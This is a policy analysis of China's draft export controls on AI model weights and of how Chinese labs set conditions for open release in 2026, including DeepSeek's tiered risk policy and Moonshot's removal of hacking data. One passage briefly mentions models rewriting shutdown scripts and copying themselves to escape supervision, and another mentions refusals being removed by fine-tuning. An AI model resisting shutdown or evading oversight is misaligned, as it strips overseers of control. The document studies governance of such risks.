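Since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first record the export in a MOFCOM online system. This also applies to exports that were already under way on that date. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks MOFCOM wants better data before it decides what to license.

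Four situations require registration: a transfer of ownership abroad, permission for foreigners to use Chinese technology, a change that puts the technology's owner or controller outside China, and anything else MOFCOM specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second. An open-weight licence gives that permission to everyone, so publishing weights under one seems to require registration.

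The form does not suit open-weight releases well. It asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), but a free model on Hugging Face has no particular recipient and no price. The form also has a space to describe exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant for open-source releases and for code that a company shares with its foreign offices.

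On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing (ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026)). The whole process took at most six days. State media had an interest in reassuring the industry, but the report named the companies, and they could have contradicted it.

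No DeepSeek model had more than 2 trillion parameters at the time, none of MiniMax's models was among ChinaTalk's four, and no Chinese model was known to have passed the computing threshold. DeepSeek and MiniMax may have registered because of the top-ten test, because of another entry such as the one on agents, or as a precaution. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is listed, and a company that depends on official goodwill will probably register when in doubt. Registration may therefore cover many more releases than the size thresholds suggest.

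This appears to be the first binding Chinese procedure that applies to developers that only publish weights. It is closer than the CAC's filing rules to the register of powerful AI systems that TC260 proposed in 2024, although it serves trade policy. MOFCOM does not seem to request safety test results, so officials would know that a powerful model is about to be released but not necessarily how dangerous it is.

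### Four cases

The table applies the draft as it stood in October to four situations. The last column assumes that MOFCOM adopts it unchanged.

| Case | Does it meet a test? | Now | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, published in July | Yes, with 2.8 trillion parameters | Probably no registration for the published weights | Published weights outside the controls |
| An unreleased successor of the same size | Yes | Register before publishing | Automatic licence to publish; ordinary licence to sell the weights abroad |
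| A much smaller model on a top-ten list | Yes, if it is ranked there when exported | Register before publishing | Same as the successor |
| A foreign company hosting Kimi K3 from downloaded weights | Yes, but the weights are public and already abroad | No registration | Outside the controls |

The exclusion applies only to the parts of Kimi K3 that Moonshot has made public. The company's unpublished training code and checkpoints would remain controlled, so Moonshot could not freely send them to a foreign partner even though the finished weights are on Hugging Face. A version that Moonshot had fine-tuned privately for an overseas customer would also be controlled.

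Moonshot would have to file before publishing K3's successor, whereas it could choose when to release K3. If MOFCOM grants licences automatically, without further questions, the requirement adds some paperwork. If it uses the filing to ask for changes, the procedure becomes a review before release. ChinaTalk expects companies to have an incentive to rush out large models before the rule is final, since it won't cover models that are already public.

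Developers probably could not avoid the draft's licence requirement by posting the weights on a Chinese website first, so that they were public before any foreigner downloaded them. Officials would probably treat the first posting as the export, since the site is open to the world, and requiring a licence for open-source releases would serve little purpose if this worked.

Arena lists a new model only after it has collected enough votes, so if a developer publishes the weights on launch day, the model may have no ranking when the export takes place. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and published the weights at about the same time. Within days, the model was among the top three on the testing site Artificial Analysis and first among available models in a coding comparison, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷*, but those rankings might have come too late to count.

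If a company first offers a model through its API, lets outsiders test it and publishes the weights two weeks later, the model would already have a ranking when the weights are released. Safety researchers recommend this kind of staged release, but under the top-ten test it would make the company more likely to need a licence. MOFCOM could fix this by counting a developer's own results at launch, or by asking for registration whenever a company expects its model to reach the top ten.

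MOFCOM's test depends on a transfer out of China, and an American cloud company that downloaded Kimi K3 in July is not making one. The company's position would change if it wanted a model directly from the developer. Z.ai already offers its models on Amazon Web Services, but supplying an unpublished model to a cloud it does not own would require an export licence, with no promise of automatic approval. The cloud company could instead wait until the weights became public.

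### What the controls are for

MOFCOM says the AI entries are meant to keep the technology safe and controllable while encouraging open source. It warns that non-state actors or malicious groups could use AI-written malware against critical systems. The essays that CISS published in March also discussed non-state actors, and Sun Chenghao had proposed adding highly capable models to export controls.

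The malware entry fits this explanation well, and the controls on biomedicine show what the ministries do when they are seriously worried about misuse. According to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), those controls would prohibit the export of techniques for making disease-causing microbes more dangerous, and the exceptions for other biomedical technology do not apply. By contrast, MOFCOM offers its most convenient procedure for large models released for download, which is the easiest way for a criminal to obtain one. Safety rankings and training efficiency also have little to do with how much harm a model could cause.

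Protecting intellectual property explains the model entries better. ChinaTalk lists frontier models, chip design and computing clusters under this purpose, and treats training data and hacking mainly as matters of state security. Publishing weights reveals a good deal about a model, but the training code and data usually stay private, and MOFCOM would still control the methods that competitors most want. Xi Jinping has said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, so officials may not see the two purposes as separate.

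A particular worry is that whole companies will move abroad. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. Under the draft, a similar change of ownership would need an export licence. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* says American investment rules led some funds to demand that Chinese companies relocate, and describes a leading AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team to the United States. Controls on ownership address this problem directly and would have little effect on open developers.

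HK01 instead presents the draft as bargaining leverage against American chip controls, and World Journal interprets it as retaliation for them. MOFCOM says the draft is not aimed at any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that Beijing was signalling that steadier relations with the West "do not mean it will stand still".

Open weights give China less leverage than rare earths do, because a foreign factory needs new magnets every month, while a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can use it indefinitely. Foreigners can also rent better closed models from American companies. China could still put pressure on users who want the next open model and cannot easily replace it, such as the teams in Uganda and Singapore that built on Qwen. But Beijing wants to win those countries over. MOFCOM promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI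 Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. That looks more like a reward for partners than a threat to users, though officials could also withhold the easier terms.

Of these explanations, intellectual property best explains the treatment of model weights. If that is the motive, limits on open release are less likely for now, since a company that publishes its weights has already decided that it gains more from wide use than from secrecy. But the licensing system would remain even if that policy changed. An official worried about misuse, or looking for leverage, could later, without a new law, remove open source from the cases that qualify for automatic licensing.

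### How to tell whether the rule limits release

If MOFCOM keeps automatic licensing for open-source releases in the final catalogue, the most important question is whether officials may refuse or delay an application, and on what grounds. A licence they must grant would work much like a notification requirement, but if they can ask for more information first, they can hold back a model without formally refusing it.

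The time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights will also help show whether licensing is affecting releases. Before the draft, Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3, and Z.ai announced a delay of up to two weeks for GLM-5.3. If covered models start to take months while models below the thresholds still come out promptly, licensing would be a likely cause. Several new models with just under 2 trillion parameters would also suggest that licensing is having an effect.

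Alibaba's planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters would be the clearest test of the rule, because their size puts them far above the threshold regardless of their ranking. If Alibaba publishes the weights soon after launch, the rule is probably not limiting much. If it keeps them private, the reason would be less certain, because Alibaba has kept a top model closed before and sells access to its models through its own cloud. A company statement, a leaked refusal or a similar decision by developers without a cloud business would make an official limit a more likely explanation.

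## April to December 2026: companies set their own conditions for releasing weights

MOFCOM's October draft would leave most decisions about open release to the companies. During 2026, several companies began to withhold weights, delay their release, or remove a model's hacking ability before releasing it. They decided case by case until 3 December, when DeepSeek published general conditions for releasing weights, including one under which it would keep a model private.

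### Spring and summer: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

In the spring, Alibaba did not release the weights of the top version of Qwen 3.6. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes a recent move away from open source among Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek went against it on 23 April by releasing V4 under the permissive MIT licence. V4 led the Chinese open models, but according to DeepSeek's own technical paper, it was three to six months behind the best closed models.

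Alibaba's brief retreat ended that summer, when it published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, as it had promised in *Kimi K3* (2026). It released a technical report and some of its infrastructure software with them, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

For about 11 days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, anyone who wanted to use the model had to go through Moonshot or a service it supplied. Such a delay is commercially useful to the developer whether or not it does any safety work in that time.

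### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to cite safety as its reason for delaying a release, according to Inc. Russia. When it introduced GLM-5.3 in August, it said it would hold back the weights for up to two weeks to make the model harder to use for attacks while keeping it useful to defenders.

The company also placed two restrictions on its hosted version of GLM-5.3 that do not apply to downloaded copies. A screening system blocks higher-risk requests, and only verified users in a programme called Cybersecurity Trusted Access can use the most sensitive offensive functions.

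The protection of the published weights therefore depended on the hardening. In two weeks, Z.ai could hardly have retrained a large model on data without hacking material, so it probably trained the model to refuse more requests, and users can undo that training.

The delay may have done more good by giving organisations time to repair their systems than by making the model safer. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights. A repair still works against an attacker who has removed the model's refusals, but many organisations would have needed more than two weeks to make one.

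Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 alongside Shield of Open Source, a programme that offers open-source developers free security audits, automated code checks and free use of the model. Inc. Russia calls the programme the first Chinese answer to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected partners, such as Apple and Cisco, a restricted model for defensive work. In July, *Kimi and Xi*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, had discussed three scenarios for Chinese AI governance, namely "Let It Rip", a "China's Glasswing" and full nationalisation.

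Z.ai's version combined Glasswing's vetted access with open release. Z.ai argued that if a few companies hold the strongest weapon, everyone should have the best defence. The argument is persuasive for small software projects that Anthropic would never invite to Glasswing. It also suited Z.ai commercially, since a security researcher at the Belgian firm Aikido called GLM-5.3 the best choice for general security work, partly because it was cheap.

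The weights came out in August, so Z.ai appears to have kept its promise. The delay was about as long as Moonshot's ordinary gap between launching K3 and releasing its weights, so Z.ai gave up little by waiting. It was still a change for Z.ai, which had published GLM-5.2's weights at about the time of that model's launch.

### Moonshot filters the training data

Moonshot took a more demanding step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found hacking material in its texts for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training and the final tuning, and in its reinforcement-learning environments, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming exercises.

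To measure the effect, the company compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not gone through these steps. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the problems, and the other version solved 90.5%. The Indian Express notes that nobody outside the company has verified the result.

The filtered model thus failed twice as often as the unfiltered one but still solved about 90% as many problems. It also beat its predecessor, K3. Moonshot had slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it, and the release left attackers looking for a downloadable model better off.

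Moonshot also reports a score of 74.7% for K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. The British and American institutes had given K3 a score of 32.2% in July. The setups may differ, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This would still allow it to release very capable models. In ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which reproduces Moonshot's results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91%. A model slightly less capable than these would meet Moonshot's aim, although it would be far better at attacks than any model criminals could already download. The limit would also rise each time an American company improved its closed models.

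Filtering is harder to undo than refusals, and the unfiltered version gives a rough idea of what a well-equipped attacker might recover by retraining the model. Few people could retrain this model because its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, too much for a single consumer graphics card. Li Xiaojian, founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but no method could eliminate the risk.

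Moonshot had promised the weights of K3.1 Pro by 4 November and published them that day, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, above the export draft's threshold of 2 trillion, so Moonshot should have had to register it with MOFCOM before publishing. The gap between launch and weights was still about as long as K3's in July, before the draft existed. If Moonshot registered the model, registration caused no visible delay.

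The two licence conditions that Metro Libre describes are commercial. A company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Very large products must display the model's name. These terms help Moonshot earn money from an open model, but they do not restrict what a small group of hackers does with it.

### Tencent and Alibaba in November

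Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Ding and Anderson do not describe the method, which matters because a filter on Tencent's own service would not prevent misuse if the company published the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models' biological abilities would follow their cyber abilities in approaching the point where they could cause real harm, so he may expect similar cuts in biology.

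Alibaba went further and released the newest flagship of its Qwen series, probably Qwen4 Max, without weights. Smaller versions may still be available to download. Ding and Anderson also list Alibaba among the companies whose recent models had weaker offensive abilities. If the flagship is one of those models, Alibaba had already reduced the danger that would best justify withholding its weights.

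### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek had published little about safety when it released earlier models. Transformer pointed out that the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, didn't mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but said that if DeepSeek had skipped the tests, it was extremely irresponsible.

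A year later DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. "Systemic risk" here means the potential for highly capable general models to cause very large-scale harm. DeepSeek names four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI.

It grades each model separately in each area against the strongest open model and the best models of any kind worldwide. ITHome describes the three levels, and Inc. Russia reports that an internal ethics committee gives the approval at L2.

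| Level | The model's ability in an area | What DeepSeek must do | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary checks | Allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, committee approval | Allowed after a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must consider releasing in stages |
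| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis | Forbidden unless DeepSeek shows a sufficient margin of safety and records it internally |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after its protective measures with an outcome it considers unacceptable. The distance between the two is the margin of safety. If the company can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it can postpone the release, replace the model with another version or limit some of its abilities. It could also offer the model through its website or API, because it assesses that form of access separately.

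According to Exame, DeepSeek plans to switch off the protections around its service when it tests a model that it may release for download. The tested model will then match a newly downloaded copy, which still has the refusals trained into its weights. Weeks earlier, Concordia AI and Z.ai had recommended testing models after hostile fine-tuning. Unless DeepSeek includes this in its red-line analysis, its tests will understate the danger.

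### A model that leads in one area

A model can be average overall and still excel at one dangerous task. Judging by Moonshot's figures, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is probably such a model. It trailed K3.1 Pro on most general tests, including a test of computer terminal work (42.3% against 65.7%). But on Moonshot's internal hacking test it scored 85.7%, above K3.1 Pro's 81.0% and GLM-5.3's 57.1%.

Suppose DeepSeek trains a successor with the same profile and wants to publish it. Its staff would go through the four areas in turn.

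1. **Chemical and biological threats.** The model is weaker than the best open one, so it is at L1.

2. **Harmful manipulation.** It is also behind here and gets the same grade.

3. **Loss of control.** The comparison is harder to make. DeepSeek could rank models by the skills they would need to escape supervision, such as copying themselves to another machine. But the danger also depends on how a model tends to behave. A less skilled model that rewrote its shutdown script more often than V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's tests could be the greater risk. Suppose the staff settle on L1.

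4. **Cyberattacks.** The model beats every open rival and equals the best closed one, so it is at L3.

Inc. Russia reports that the L3 grade in a single area is enough to block the release of the model's weights. A company that relied on the model's overall ranking would probably have released them.

DeepSeek would then have to choose whether to keep the weights private and sell access through its API, or to remove hacking material from the training data, as Moonshot did, and grade the model again. If that cut the score by a tenth, the model might drop to L2. DeepSeek could then carry out the remaining checks, ask the committee for approval and give the weights to a few security firms before publishing them.

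### A threshold that moves with competitors

DeepSeek's policy, like Concordia AI and Z.ai's rules for open weights, allows lighter checks for a model that adds little to what is already available. Comparing a model with what is available also gives a company a quick first answer without requiring it to estimate the harm the model might do.

A weakness of both sets of rules is that small increases in ability add up. Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro raised the level below which DeepSeek can treat a model as L1. If DeepSeek then publishes an L2 model, it will raise that level for its own next release and for any competitor with a similar rule.

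The frontier also moves, and it consists mostly of closed models. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind it, so a model at L3 in January could be at L2 by July even if neither the model nor society's defences had changed.

DeepSeek would also have to measure the frontier, which is difficult because American companies' public models often refuse offensive tasks and Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview out of general release. If DeepSeek counted refusals as failures, it would underestimate the frontier and apply L3 too early, which is the safer mistake. If it relied on Moonshot's table, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would mean that an open model could solve 99% of the test and still be at L2.

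On other tests, the levels are very close together. In the same table, V4.1 Flash scored 80.0% on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, while the best open model scored 80.6% and the best closed one 81.9%. A model could therefore move from L1 to L3 by gaining two points, a difference that could come from chance or a small change in the test setup. DeepSeek would need to choose tests that separate models clearly and measure dangerous abilities, or the grades would mean little.

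The red lines could correct for this because they do not depend on competitors. But according to ITHome, a red-line analysis is required only at L2 and L3, so a model just behind a very dangerous open rival would be at L1 and could skip it.

### DeepSeek as its own judge

DeepSeek says it based its red lines mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. This is a fair description of the science, and a precise number might only give false certainty. But two careful experts could disagree about whether the same results left a sufficient margin. Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* says cybersecurity experts will assess the risk. If so, they would be better placed to judge the risks of hacking than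 those of biology or manipulation.

DeepSeek also keeps the record of its decision internally. None of the steps that ITHome, Exame and Inc. Russia describe gives an outside reviewer a say, and the ethics committee is DeepSeek's own. If the company published an L3 model, outsiders would know that it claimed a sufficient margin, but they could not check the claim before the weights were public.

An internal record still has some value because staff have to write down a reason, and officials could ask to see it after an accident. Under the conditional exemption in Zhou Hui's second model law, a developer would need this kind of evidence to limit its liability.

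DeepSeek could add outside checks without much difficulty by making an assessment like the one it commissioned from Concordia AI for V4 Pro a condition of every L2 and L3 release. Li Xiaojian argues, in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, that open weights let outsiders scrutinize models more than closed weights do. This is true after release, but the L3 condition requires a judgement before release, when an open model is as hard for outsiders to inspect as a closed one.

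### DeepSeek's case for staying open

DeepSeek says in its policy that it wants to manage risk without treating openness as a risk in itself. It says the question is usually how and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it. It values open weights for research, competition and independent checks on safety, and says the policy does not close any particular model. In an earlier explanation of how it trains its models, DeepSeek described open source as its approach and presented openness as a way to make technology available to more people.

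In July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakable principle that applied even to the most powerful models, and that he saw no benefit in closed models such as ByteDance's. This account comes from Russian retellings quoted in AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* (2026), so the wording is uncertain. AiF regards the December policy as a clear change of tone. Liang's reported principle conflicts with the L3 rule unless one of them allows exceptions, because L3 consists of DeepSeek's most powerful models.

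The two statements are about different things, however. Liang seems to have been telling investors that secrecy would not make DeepSeek more successful, and the policy does not contradict this. In a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, he said China should contribute to technology instead of free riding on others' inventions. Someone could hold both views and still withhold a model that might help people attack a power grid.

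ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek began looking for outside investment around April 2026 to train larger models and to keep its staff, after losing core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Investors who expect a return may prefer products that only DeepSeek can sell.

### State pressure, business or safety

The order of events helps to separate the possible motives, though companies can have several at once.

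| Decision | What had happened shortly before | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba keeps the top Qwen 3.6 closed, spring | No known official talks about limits | Business |
| Alibaba publishes Qwen 3.8 Max, summer | DeepSeek and other rivals had published theirs | Competition |
| Z.ai delays GLM-5.3, August | Attack on Hugging Face; MOFCOM's talks, which included Z.ai | Safety and reputation; official pressure possible |
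| Moonshot filters K3.1 Pro, announced October | British and American tests of K3; official warnings in September; export draft | Safety and reputation |
| Tencent reduces Hy4's cyber functions, November | Export draft; CrowdStrike's report on hackers using DeepSeek | Unclear |
| Alibaba withholds its new flagship, November | Export draft; Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro | Business, perhaps with official pressure |
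| DeepSeek publishes its policy, December | Export draft; CrowdStrike's report; two critical assessments of its models | Mixed |

Ding and Anderson describe the autumn cuts in models' hacking ability as following MOFCOM's proposal. The published draft came too late to have caused Moonshot's cut. The company announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared, and it could hardly have filtered the data, trained the model and trained a second version for comparison in that time. Moonshot may have known about the proposal earlier, since MOFCOM says it consulted major companies beforehand. But the British and American tests in July had already exposed K3's weak safeguards, and Moonshot had about three months to respond.

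Official signals grew stronger in November, when the National Development and Reform Commission said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. One of its officials said the country intended to build security into development. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees models' cyber abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls. This could explain why companies reduced those abilities, but it's a weaker explanation for closing a model altogether, because the draft offers an easy licence for open release and Moonshot published a model above the size threshold while the draft was pending.

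Alibaba's decisions fit its business interests better than they fit government pressure. It had withheld the weights of a top model before the reported talks with MOFCOM, and it can sell access to its models through its large cloud service. It released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max after officials had begun to discuss limits, the opposite of what official pressure would predict. Officials may have given it a private instruction in the autumn, but there is no public evidence of one.

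American policy gave the developers another reason to be careful. In July the White House was leaning towards banning particular Chinese open models on national security grounds rather than all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the *New York Times*. A company that reduced its model's hacking ability could hope to avoid a ban. Moonshot had more to lose than most, because it was valued at about $50 billion and was aiming for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Concern for reputation or for safety would lead to the same measures here, so outsiders have no good way to tell which one motivated a company.

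Actualno calls DeepSeek's policy a direct result of the change in Chinese attitudes, including TC260's third framework. The timing is consistent with this, but DeepSeek didn't adopt TC260's method of grading risk. DeepSeek's term "systemic risk" and its four risk areas closely match the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suggests the company also had foreign regulators in mind.

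The policy probably matters most at L2 for now. DeepSeek's strongest models sometimes lead other open models but usually trail the leading closed ones, so they would now need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek took these steps for V3.2. They take some time but need not stop a release.

If DeepSeek withheld an L3 model, it would be harder to tell whether its motive was safety or profit. Inc. Russia points out that DeepSeek's customers can now switch to Alibaba's or Moonshot's open models if it withholds its own, which makes closing a model expensive. But a model at the global frontier might have no open equal, and customers who wanted it would have to pay for access to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek could therefore profit most from withholding the models that are most dangerous to release.
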